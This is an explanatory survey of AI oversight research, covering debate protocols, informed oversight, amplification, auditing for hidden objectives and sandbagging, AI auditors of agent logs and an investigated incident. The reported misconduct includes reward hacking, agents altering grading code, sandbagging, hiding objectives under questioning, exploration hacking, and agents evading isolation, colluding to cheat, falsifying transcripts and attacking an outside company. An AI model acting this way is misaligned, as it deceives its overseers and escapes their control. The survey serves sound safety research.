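In the factoring example, Bob can now admit that he doesn't know where the factor is. If it is equally likely to be in any of the 1,024 ranges, he gives a probability of 0 to the claim that all of them are free of factors. When the ranges are split into two halves, he says that exactly one half is free of factors and that each is equally likely to be the one. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing. After ten rounds they reach a single range, which Bob says is free of factors with probability 1,023/1,024. If Alice bets that this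 is too low, she gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. Under the original rules, Bob lost almost every debate because of the same ignorance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without using much more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against every estimator if the prover can answer all the subclaims and the argument is stable.

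Stability means that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, for some small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A claim that fails if any one of 1,024 entries is wrong has ρ = 1,024. Bob could give each entry a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, which is hard to tell from certainty, and still maintain that one of them must be wrong.

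So if N really is prime, an honest Alice can't expect to win by going through the ranges and needs a more stable argument. If none exists, the protocol rejects her claim even though it is true. The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims, and it protects against false ones without it. It is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, where a single bad step invalidates the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proof for those instead.

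The amount of training and computing power needed depends on the shape of the argument. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, training might need about a thousand debates to get a clear signal. The bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An argument like the one about the drug, with many studies side by side, is therefore stable but needs a lot of computing power unless Alice can arrange it in small groups without losing the stability.

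The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him using a procedure that consults the right answers at every step, and the paper notes that nobody could run it. The result has already needed one repair, when three of its authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and fixed it by redefining stability.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

Human time may be the scarcest resource in training. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of it a debate can use. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays optimally.

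Naming one of 1,024 entries takes ten bits, one for each time Bob chose a half. The paper's general method is similar. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob writes the address of one he disputes. The judge reads the address and then three more bits, which are the result at that address and the operation's two inputs. For a calculation with s operations, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total.

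According to the main theorem, the problems that a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, for a question n bits long, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. In this class, a PSPACE solver may also use a polynomially long note prepared in advance for each question length. The proof that so few bits are enough uses debate to check the judge's own calculation. A polynomial-time judge can decide these problems by reading a whole debate, so Alice writes out that calculation too, and the judge checks only the operation that Bob disputes. Conversely, if a judge reads so few bits, there are only polynomially many places it could look, whatever those bits turn out to be, so a debate of polynomial length is enough.

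According to the paper, the judge needs to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. Strictly, 20 is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question. If judging the full debate took 10¹² operations, the square of the question's length, the judge would need to read 43 bits. That is still very little, although a person checking a step also has to understand it.

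Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so this result doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments. They leave open whether so few bits would be enough if the debaters had limited computing power, or if they didn't know how the judge works.

### Whether training would find the winning strategy

Training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory largely ignored this problem. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly by solving harder computational problems. If AI systems instead surpass people by learning more about the world, a theory of oversight has to be about learning.

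In their model, a new question arrives in each round. A Proposer answers yes or no, a Responder argues against that answer, and the judge announces a verdict. At the start, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges, and they have to learn from the verdicts which arguments work. They never see the right answers. The number of wrong answers the Proposer gives measures how badly learning has gone.

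The usual goal of losing as few debates as possible is a poor guide for the Responder. No reply can defeat a correct answer backed by the right argument, so in the worst case the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Minimizing worst-case losses therefore gives it no reason to prefer one reply to another. Lechner and colleagues construct a game with one question in which the Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and a weak argument. If the Responder goes along with that answer, the Proposer wins, never changes its answer and is wrong in every round. The average over 1,000 rounds is therefore at least 250 wrong answers.

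The proposed remedy is to score the Responder on regret, its losses minus the rounds that no Responder could have won. In the same game, a Responder that minimises regret can oppose every answer. If it does, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. The failure comes partly from worst-case reasoning. A Responder trained on actual verdicts would lose every round by agreeing, so it would have good reason to try something else.

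In another constructed example, opposed debaters can minimise regret and still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Every possible judge in this example supports the same answers to all questions but one, and a single verdict settles that one. Cooperating debaters can use this knowledge, but opposed debaters are trying to win and must guess the winning argument for each new question.

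For cooperating debaters, the paper defines a debate learning dimension, d, as the smallest limit that debaters who don't choose at random can guarantee on the number of mistakes. If d is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then in some cases every pair of debaters makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. A learner who sees the right answers, with k of them corrupted, can usually do much better, because its error rate can fall over time to the rate of corruption. But in debate, the error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's. Lechner and colleagues limit the damage with a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

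The judges in these proofs were constructed to make the proofs work, so debates between language models may not have the same problem. Getting real debaters to cooperate would also be hard. The cooperating debaters in the theoretical model are algorithms designed to find the right answer. Developers can't reward real systems for being right when nobody knows the right answers, and rewarding both debaters for the same verdict would invite collusion.

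### What a safety case needs besides a good game

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what such an argument would require for a system trained by debate. Their example is a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

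The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

A good protocol mainly supports the second claim. The first could fail through exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might hold back an objection to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, or evidence that the system isn't passing up substantial rewards, but they don't know how to obtain robust ones. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't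 avoiding better strategies.

Even the second claim needs more than a theorem, because training won't average out biases that human judges share. Developers could measure these biases in trial debates on questions with known answers, though the results might not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. A dishonest debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and the judge wouldn't notice because they see only one branch. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent, would expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. The sketch doesn't yet include any evidence for stability. Debate has so far helped judges mostly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, which is a limited basis for trusting it with a system that simply reasons better than the judge.

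To support the third claim, the company would keep holding debates about the system's answers and actions and retraining it on the verdicts. The fourth claim limits where the company can use the system. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, the company has to assume that those are the ten most damaging actions the system could get away with, and show that ten aren't enough for serious sabotage. The finished paper also has to pass a series of further debates, and the company discards it if it fails any. None of this would help where a single action could be catastrophic.

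Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They identify three dangers but work through only false research, leaving malicious code and escape from the data centre for later.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the way AI researchers use safety cases in general. Established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it. On that view, a developer should first identify how an automated researcher could cause harm and then choose a training method on that basis, rather than start with debate and look for a setting that can tolerate its errors.

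## The case for an overseer that finds out what the agent knows

Debate depends on an opponent to raise whatever the judge would otherwise miss. In 2016, two years before he co-authored the debate proposal, Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem, which arises even when the evaluator, or overseer, is smarter than the agent. The agent may know something about its own work that the overseer doesn't, so the overseer may reward work it would reject if it knew the same thing. This problem motivates overseers that question the agent, run experiments on it and examine its internal workings.

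### Why a smarter overseer can reward the wrong thing

Suppose an agent has to write original stories. A polished original is worth 10 points, a clumsy original 6 and a copied story nothing. The overseer knows that one polished story in ten is a copy, but it can't search every book, so it gives each polished story 9 points, which is their average value. The agent, however, knows which stories it copied. If it can't write a polished original, it earns 9 points for copying and 6 for a clumsy original, so training favours copying.

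The overseer can't solve this by becoming more suspicious. If it assumes that half of all polished stories are copies, it gives each polished story 5 points. Copying is then no longer the best strategy, but an agent that can write polished originals now scores higher by writing clumsy ones.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, gives the general condition. An overseer B gives an agent A the reward B(y) for an action y whose true value is U(y). Maximizing the reward amounts to maximizing the true value if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that nothing A knows would help it predict the overseer's errors:

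E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every action y that A could take,

where E_A is the average given everything A knows. For a copied story, the left side is 9 and the right side is 0. The overseer's errors cancel out across all stories, but that doesn't help, because the agent knows where they fall.

A more intelligent overseer may still lack a fact that the agent knows. In Arbital's example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many valid solutions and hands over part of the grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably be different, so it can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to any complete solution. This is easy to fix, because an honest agent benefits from showing the rest of the grid.

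Pictures with hidden messages are harder to deal with. An overseer that can't detect the messages has to give pictures the same score whether or not they contain one. There is no short proof that a picture contains no message, and an agent that has hidden one has no reason to mention it. A comment on the Arbital entry therefore raises the question of how an overseer can elicit the arguments against an action. Plagiarism is a problem of this kind, since naming the source proves that a story is a copy, but there is no similarly simple proof that a story is original.

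An overseer could also refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand. For example, people could reject a particle accelerator design if nobody can follow the agent's reasons for it, but Christiano objects that always doing this would rule out a large range of things AI could achieve. Actions also don't divide neatly into those people understand and those they don't, because even an ordinary action has consequences that nobody foresees.

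### What "more capable" has to mean

A professor may know far more than a student and still not know that the student copied an essay. So for informed oversight, a more capable overseer has to be one that knows everything relevant that the agent knows. This is nearly the opposite of the hope behind debate, where complexity results allow the judge to be much weaker than the debaters.

In later work, Christiano called an overseer with this property universal. People would trust its beliefs over the agent's, whatever they learned about the agent's beliefs. Suppose such an overseer rewards each action with its best estimate of that action's value. If the agent chooses one action over another because the reward is higher, the overseer must believe the chosen action is better, and anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and their own must agree.

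The overseer can't rely on the agent's own account of its beliefs, because the agent may conceal one. Christiano therefore allows other ways of attributing beliefs, such as inferring them from the agent's code and memory. These methods need some limits. For example, a program that answers yes to every question will answer yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody would conclude that it knows the theorem is true.

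An overseer that knows everything the agent knows can still miss two kinds of failure. An agent might behave well until some future event triggers different behaviour. It needn't represent this as a plan during training, so the overseer may have nothing to find. Training can also favour reasoning that happens to trigger an error in the overseer, even if nothing in the agent identifies it as an exploit. Because training changes an agent gradually, the overseer could address the second problem by inspecting a series of earlier versions, finding where the exploit began and retraining from just before that point. But it would still have to recognise the exploit in at least one version, and future training methods may be less gradual.

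### Building the overseer from copies

Christiano's plan for obtaining such an overseer was amplification, which builds a strong overseer from many copies of a weaker one.

1. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones and gives each to a copy of the current agent. The copies can split their questions further and pass them on.
2. Developers train a new agent to give the team's answers by itself, or to earn the team's approval.
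3. The person receives copies of the new agent, and the process starts again.

If each question splits into ten and this happens at three levels, there are 1,110 copies. To check a story for plagiarism, the thousand copies at the lowest level could compare it with 50 books each, or 50,000 in total. They still could not cover a library of several million books.

The copies also have the advantage of resembling the agent. If the agent looked up a book while writing, the team can check the record of what it read. If the agent memorised the passage during training, the passage is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which the copies share. In that sense the team already has the information, but it still has to extract that information and put it into words a person can use. Christiano wasn't sure that any general method of doing so exists.

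Amplification is also expensive. If checking an attempt costs ten times as much as making it, developers can check at most one attempt in ten without spending more on oversight than on the attempts themselves. With 1,110 copies, each costing as much to run as the agent, they can check at most one in 1,110. The rest of the time, the agent has to learn from cheaper signals, as in the scheme Amodei and colleagues suggested for their cleaning robot.

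### Paying the agent to explain itself

Perhaps the agent would reveal what it knows if developers rewarded it for doing so. Christiano considered making the agent's reward the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objected that the two parts of this reward can conflict.

In the story example, a copied story that would have earned 9 points earns 0 once the agent admits to copying it. If the admission earns a bonus of 3, the agent does better by keeping quiet. If the bonus is 10, the agent does best by copying a story and confessing, because a clumsy original story earns only 6 points and gives the agent little to reveal.

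Saunders proposed an overseer that accumulates information. It scores each action before reading the accompanying explanation, but uses all earlier explanations to do so. It rewards explanations only for new information. The first time the agent copies a story and explains how, it earns 9 points for the story and 3 for the explanation. The overseer now knows the trick, so using it again earns nothing. Each story is a separate training episode, so the agent has no incentive to do badly in one to gain in another.

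This works only if an explanation helps the overseer with a whole class of actions. A general sign of memorised text, for example, could expose many thefts beyond the one exposed by naming the copied novel. Saunders also warned that explanations would be hard to learn if each kind earned a reward only once, and that an agent might master a trick some time before it could explain it well. The overseer could not detect the trick until then, and tricks with no generalisable explanation would remain hidden. The overseer also needs some measure of how informative an explanation is, and the agent could game that measure too.

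### Questions, experiments and a look inside

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the predictions to search for actions whose results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may contain the information that the footage is false, but people can't tell that from the footage.

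Asking the model is a natural first step, but training it to answer honestly is difficult. If people grade its answers by the footage, a model that describes what the cameras show scores just as well as one that describes what really happened.

An overseer can run experiments to get evidence beyond what the agent says about itself. To test for plagiarism, the overseer could give the agent the opening lines of many published passages and see which ones it continues word for word. It could also change a single detail of a task and compare the agent's behaviour in the two versions. The agent still produces every reply, so it could bias the result, but it would first have to work out what the overseer is comparing. Developers can also read the agent's internal activity while it writes, and look for patterns that appear when it processes a known book.

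Simply reviewing finished work is likely to become less reliable as training goes on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that optimization pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan to train an AI system that investigates other AI systems. Transluce, the nonprofit behind the plan, wants people to be able to ask in ordinary language whether a model has an objective it would deny, or when it sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability). The oversight model would turn the question into a program and search for cases that satisfy it. People could then run the program to check those cases.

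Steinhardt's sandbagging program works as follows:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks of a given type, such as moderately difficult programming problems.
2. The program gives each task to the model under investigation twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another model rates the skill shown in each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and reports whether the difference is more than 1.5 points.

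Each run tests one type of task. To find where the model sandbags, the oversight model has to propose types for which the difference is large. Steinhardt describes this as Bayesian inference about which types of task are likely, given that the difference exceeds 1.5. If one type in 100 shows such a difference, finding one takes about 100 runs on average with random guessing, and about four with an oversight model that guesses correctly a quarter of the time.

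Other programs could retrain the model on new data, alter its internal activity or read that activity directly. Steinhardt calls all of these "Pythonic world models", after the programming language Python. In these programs, the model under investigation is a small world that some commands change and others measure. The plan's central hypothesis is that such programs can express any well-defined question about oversight.

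Transluce would train the oversight model in three stages:

1. It learns from a large and varied collection of programs and their outputs, which Transluce plans to generate with the help of existing research papers. Given some of a program's outputs, it has to predict the others.
2. RLVR teaches it to reason at length about harder problems, such as finding a rare type of task that triggers a behaviour. Running the program shows whether it succeeded.
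3. Fine-tuning teaches it to take questions in ordinary language and turn them into programs.

Steinhardt plans to scale up in steps, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to check at each step whether the method is on track. By November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page listed follow-up work on predicting the effects of fine-tuning and on scaling interpretability tools to trillion-parameter models.

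The plan's great attraction is a nearly unlimited supply of ground truth, since anyone can learn a program's output by running it. Steinhardt says that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", which is true of the outputs, but a correct output can still be a wrong answer to the original question. In the sandbagging program, a fixed judge rates the replies. If the label makes the model write more cautiously and the judge rates that style lower, the program will report sandbagging where there is none. A model that recognises tests by some other sign will show no difference. Someone still has to decide whether the program measures the right thing, though that is much less work than reading thousands of replies.

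Developers also have to choose whether to use the oversight model for audits or to set rewards. Christiano's original problem was about rewards, but setting rewards gives the agent repeated chances to learn what the experiments miss. Occasional audits give it fewer chances, but they don't correct the rewards that shaped the agent.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Investigators can practise on a model with a hidden objective that someone else already knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic. One group gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training tried to find it.

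The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want it. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained the model on fictional articles and reports describing these errors. After this training, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original model had. Then the researchers rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them, and it began to exploit the other five as well. It even exploited new errors it read about in a news article while answering an unrelated question.

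This is close to the situation Christiano had in mind, because the agent knows where the evaluator goes wrong and uses that knowledge. At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing when asked. To make the game harder, the researchers trained it to keep the objective secret, even under hostile questioning.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model itself and a representative sample of its training data | Yes |
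| One | Only the ability to send the model prompts and read its replies | No |

The three successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They got some of their clues from interrogation techniques that made the model reveal secrets, and others from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, each ideally tied to a recognisable topic. The fastest team used the autoencoder to find the documents that described the errors. Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search, which compares texts by their meaning, could also have found them.

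The result is encouraging for developers, who have access to their own training data, but less so for outsiders who can only talk to the model. However, the training data included documents that explicitly described the secret, and an objective that grew out of millions of ordinary rewards might leave no such documents. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to show which technique works best.

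Investigators did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, even though they could examine the models' internals and train them further. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Questioning and testing failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Linear probes, which look for a simple signal in a model's internal activity, showed more promise but were also vulnerable when used naively. Pursuing a hidden aim leaves signs of that aim, but a model that hides an ability can look like one that lacks it.

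### Investigators need rewards too

An auditor trained by reinforcement learning is itself an agent with an evaluator that it can game. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with both of the simple rewards they tried first. One reward depended on how concerning the auditor's findings were, and the other on whether it had correctly identified a behaviour that the researchers had planted in the target model's instructions. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they hadn't established.

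Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and chose the better one. Half of the training cases contained no planted behaviour, so that the auditor also learned when to report nothing. Rosu and Wang found that these cases were necessary to keep false alarms rare. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives.

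So developers can train a fairly small model to investigate well. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus, but was still poor. Poor realism is a weakness if the model under investigation can recognise a test and behave better during it. Rosu and Wang also knew the answer in each case because the behaviours were planted, whereas developers investigating a new model for unknown faults don't.

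### How much misconduct do AI auditors catch?

An overseer can also read agents' records, including their written reasoning. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. The study used logs of agents working on programming and research tasks, from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Human reviewers had labelled the misconduct in some of these logs. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested, and to three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of logs showing risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

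Hall and Thompson set the auditors' threshold so that they flagged 5% of innocent logs. The best auditors then caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. For example, every auditor caught one agent that had altered the grading code to give itself full marks and had said so in its reasoning, but more ambiguous cases went undetected. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

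The sandbagging figure deserves less confidence than the reward-hacking figure, because most of the sandbagging logs came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task. The researchers then removed the instruction from the models' reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

False alarms are the larger difficulty. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, says GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. Ratios like this arise because most logs contain no misconduct. Suppose 200 of 10,000 logs do. An auditor that catches 98% of them and flags 5% of the rest raises 196 correct alarms and 490 false ones. If only ten logs contain misconduct, it raises about ten correct alarms and 500 false ones. Reducing false alarms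 means missing more real cases.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. In the example with 200 bad logs, the auditor flags 6.86% of all logs. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 98% detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (0.0686 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct share of bad logs.

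This calculation needs accurate error rates for the agents in question. If the auditor actually flags 6% of innocent logs but its users assume 5%, the calculation gives 3.1% instead of 2%.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the measures meant to isolate them from one another, cooperated to cheat on the test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Semafor compared the length of the transcripts to that of roughly 10,000 novels.

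No small team could read that much in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed large groups of other agents. The work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating a million training attempts as thoroughly would cost about $300 million, so developers could afford it for only a small sample.

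The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check. METR gives three reasons for doubt:

- The analysts made mistakes that the researchers noticed only later, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and there are probably others that nobody has found.
- They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to say plainly that an act of deception was malicious. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the act.
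- They may have been deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have.

Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the evidence wasn't entirely trustworthy. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

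About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the analysts used. Amplification relies on this kind of resemblance, because copies of an agent have the best chance of knowing what it knows. But copies may also share its errors and accept its excuses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives shared weights, data and training as reasons to expect AI systems' outputs to be more correlated than people's. Using an unrelated model might reduce that risk, though it would have to discover from outside what a copy already contains. Hall and Thompson have begun to study the related question of whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

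## The case that better evaluators only postpone the failure

Retraining an evaluator, giving it a critic and letting it investigate all make its verdicts harder to game. In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that no such improvement is enough if the agent's goal is the verdict itself. An agent with that goal has a reason to look for its evaluator's mistakes, and a better evaluator doesn't remove that reason. In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar conclusion from how training works, without assuming anything about the agent's goals.

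### Wanting the grade

The argument is against what Turner calls grader optimization. Suppose developers want an agent that makes diamonds. They build an evaluator that reads a plan and predicts how many diamonds it will yield, and they succeed in making an agent whose only goal is to find the plan with the highest prediction. One plan would make 1,000 diamonds, and the evaluator predicts 1,000. Another would make none but causes the evaluator to predict a million. The agent prefers the second plan. It doesn't have to tamper with the evaluator, which could even be a formula used only in the agent's own planning.

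Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school and behave well. One child comes to value hard work and good behaviour. The other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. While she is smarter than they are, the two act much alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover a scribble on a blackboard that would push her rating from the usual 8 or 9 to ten million. The first child has no reason to look for the scribble, because he values hard work and drawing it isn't hard work.

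Someone can use an evaluation to make a choice without being a grader optimizer. In Turner's example, he picks one of five plans for a day with his brother by asking which sounds the most fun. His sense of fun guides the choice, but his goal is to enjoy the day. If his only goal were to carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun, he would also have a reason to look for plans that trick him into overrating them, such as one with a description so funny that he misjudged how fun the day would be.

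The argument therefore covers agents that have taken the verdict as their goal, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. Turner thinks agents are fairly unlikely to tamper with their rewards, because reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Developers can deliberately produce something close to a grader optimizer, as Marks and colleagues did when they trained a model to produce what reward models rate highly.

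### How a search finds the evaluator's mistakes

If someone picks the highest-rated of many options, its rating is probably too high, because an error in its favour helped it win. This is the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows.

Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but gets the top rating. A person who compares five plans has a 0.0005% chance of finding one. An agent that compares a million random plans has a 63% chance, and with ten million it is almost certain to find one. An evaluator with a thousand times fewer such errors would cut the chance at a million plans to 0.1%. But if the agent has ten options at each step, there are a million plans of six steps and a billion of nine, so looking three steps further ahead cancels the improvement if such errors are equally common among the longer plans. An agent that understands how its evaluator works could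 find one faster than by searching at random.

Turner doesn't expect thoughtful human evaluators to avoid this problem. In one example, enhanced people spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would yield, a setup similar to Christiano's amplification. Turner argues that there are so many possible plans that some would impair the people studying them and make them write down an enormous number. Simple goals don't help either. An agent that searches hard enough for the best-rated way to move one strawberry is also searching for the evaluator's mistakes about strawberries, which suggests to Turner that the problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

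Nobody has found such a plan, and a real agent would examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Turner's conclusion is strongest for an idealised agent that considers every plan, and weakens as the search narrows.

Quantilization is one way to narrow the search. The agent picks at random from, say, the top-rated 1% of some ordinary collection of plans. If one plan in a million in that collection fools the evaluator, the agent picks such a plan at most one time in 10,000, however much the evaluator overrates it. Turner worries about where the collection would come from and whether its top 1% would contain plans that really make a lot of diamonds. If the collection consists of things people would normally do, the agent is safe largely because it does nothing very unusual, which limits its use for superhuman work.

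### Higher walls around the same reward

Millidge's argument starts from the premise that when an attempt games the evaluator and scores well, training makes similar attempts more common. On this account, "hacking" is a misleading word, because the agent has correctly found the maximum of the reward it was given, and the developers don't like where that maximum is.

Millidge compares the agent to a ball resting in a shallow dip on a hillside, with a deep valley further down. The dip is the behaviour developers want, and the valley is gaming. Adding a reward model that spots known tricks, or a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, raises the rim of the dip. The ball then needs a harder push to escape, but the valley is still lower. Longer tasks with more possible actions give the ball more directions in which to escape, and developers push harder every year, so people who fix each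 trick by hand are working against a growing force.

An oversight league would have machines do the patching as well. Millidge expects this to be an important part of any solution, and to work for a while. But the agent gets a score for every attempt, while the evaluator has to learn what people want from a limited supply of human judgements. If the agent makes a million attempts and people label a thousand of them, each label has to cover a thousand attempts on average. Some attempts will be ambiguous. For example, an agent might speed up a program by removing a feature that hardly anyone uses. Whether that counts as cheating depends on preferences that the program's owners may never have formed.

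Millidge concedes that the evaluator might learn much more from a human label than the agent learns from a score. If so, a small supply of labels could improve the evaluator a lot, and the long-run prediction of failure would be much less certain. Millidge gives no estimate of how far labels generalise.

Another remedy is to make the agent unsure of its goal. Suppose action A is worth 10 on the likely reading of the developers' wishes and −1,000 on an unlikely one, while action B is worth 9 on both. An agent certain of the likely reading picks A. An agent that gives the unlikely reading a 10% chance values A at −91 on average and B at 9, so it picks B. But someone has to think of the unlikely reading and give it a sensible probability. Millidge, who has worked on such schemes, calls the purely probabilistic approach disappointing in practice, because the missing information about the goal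 is also needed to set the probabilities.

### Appeals, confessions and audits

Millidge also believes current practice is nowhere near these limits. The main example is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident that METR investigated. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents had already begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet.

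As Millidge reads it, the incident didn't come from deep ignorance about human values, since an ordinary language model would have said, if asked, that attacking an outside company was wrong. The agents had been given tasks they couldn't do because the necessary files were missing from their workspace. The automatic check couldn't detect this, the agents had no way to report it, and they could get a reward only by cheating. They discussed their plans in fairly plain English, and apparently no one noticed.

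Under Millidge's proposal, an agent that believes a task is impossible, or that its evaluator is broken, can appeal. It must attach evidence that a separate evaluator can check, such as proof that a file is missing, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. Hard cases go to more expensive evaluators and finally to a person. If the task was impossible, the attempt doesn't count and the agent starts afresh.

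To discourage frivolous appeals, training uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the agent's stated probability that an appeal will succeed and the outcome. If an appeal has a 30% chance of succeeding, an agent that says 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that says 90% averages 0.57, so agents do best by being honest. Developers would also give the agent some tasks they know to be impossible and penalise it for not appealing.

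The main evaluator keeps an archive of past tricks and designs new tests around them. After each task, the agent writes a confession, an idea Millidge takes from OpenAI. The agent earns a separate reward for an accurate confession, so it can gain by admitting to a trick even if the trick worked. A second-level evaluator compares the two reports.

| Main evaluator | Confession | Next step |
|---|---|---|
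| Finds no trick | Admits none | The agent keeps its reward, but a small random share of these cases gets an expensive audit |
| Finds a trick | Admits none | If the trick is real, the evaluator gains and the agent loses for hiding it |
| Finds no trick | Admits a trick | If the trick is real, the confession earns a reward, the evaluator loses and the trick goes into the archive |
| Finds a trick | Admits the same trick | The evaluator and the confession both gain, and the agent loses its reward for the task |

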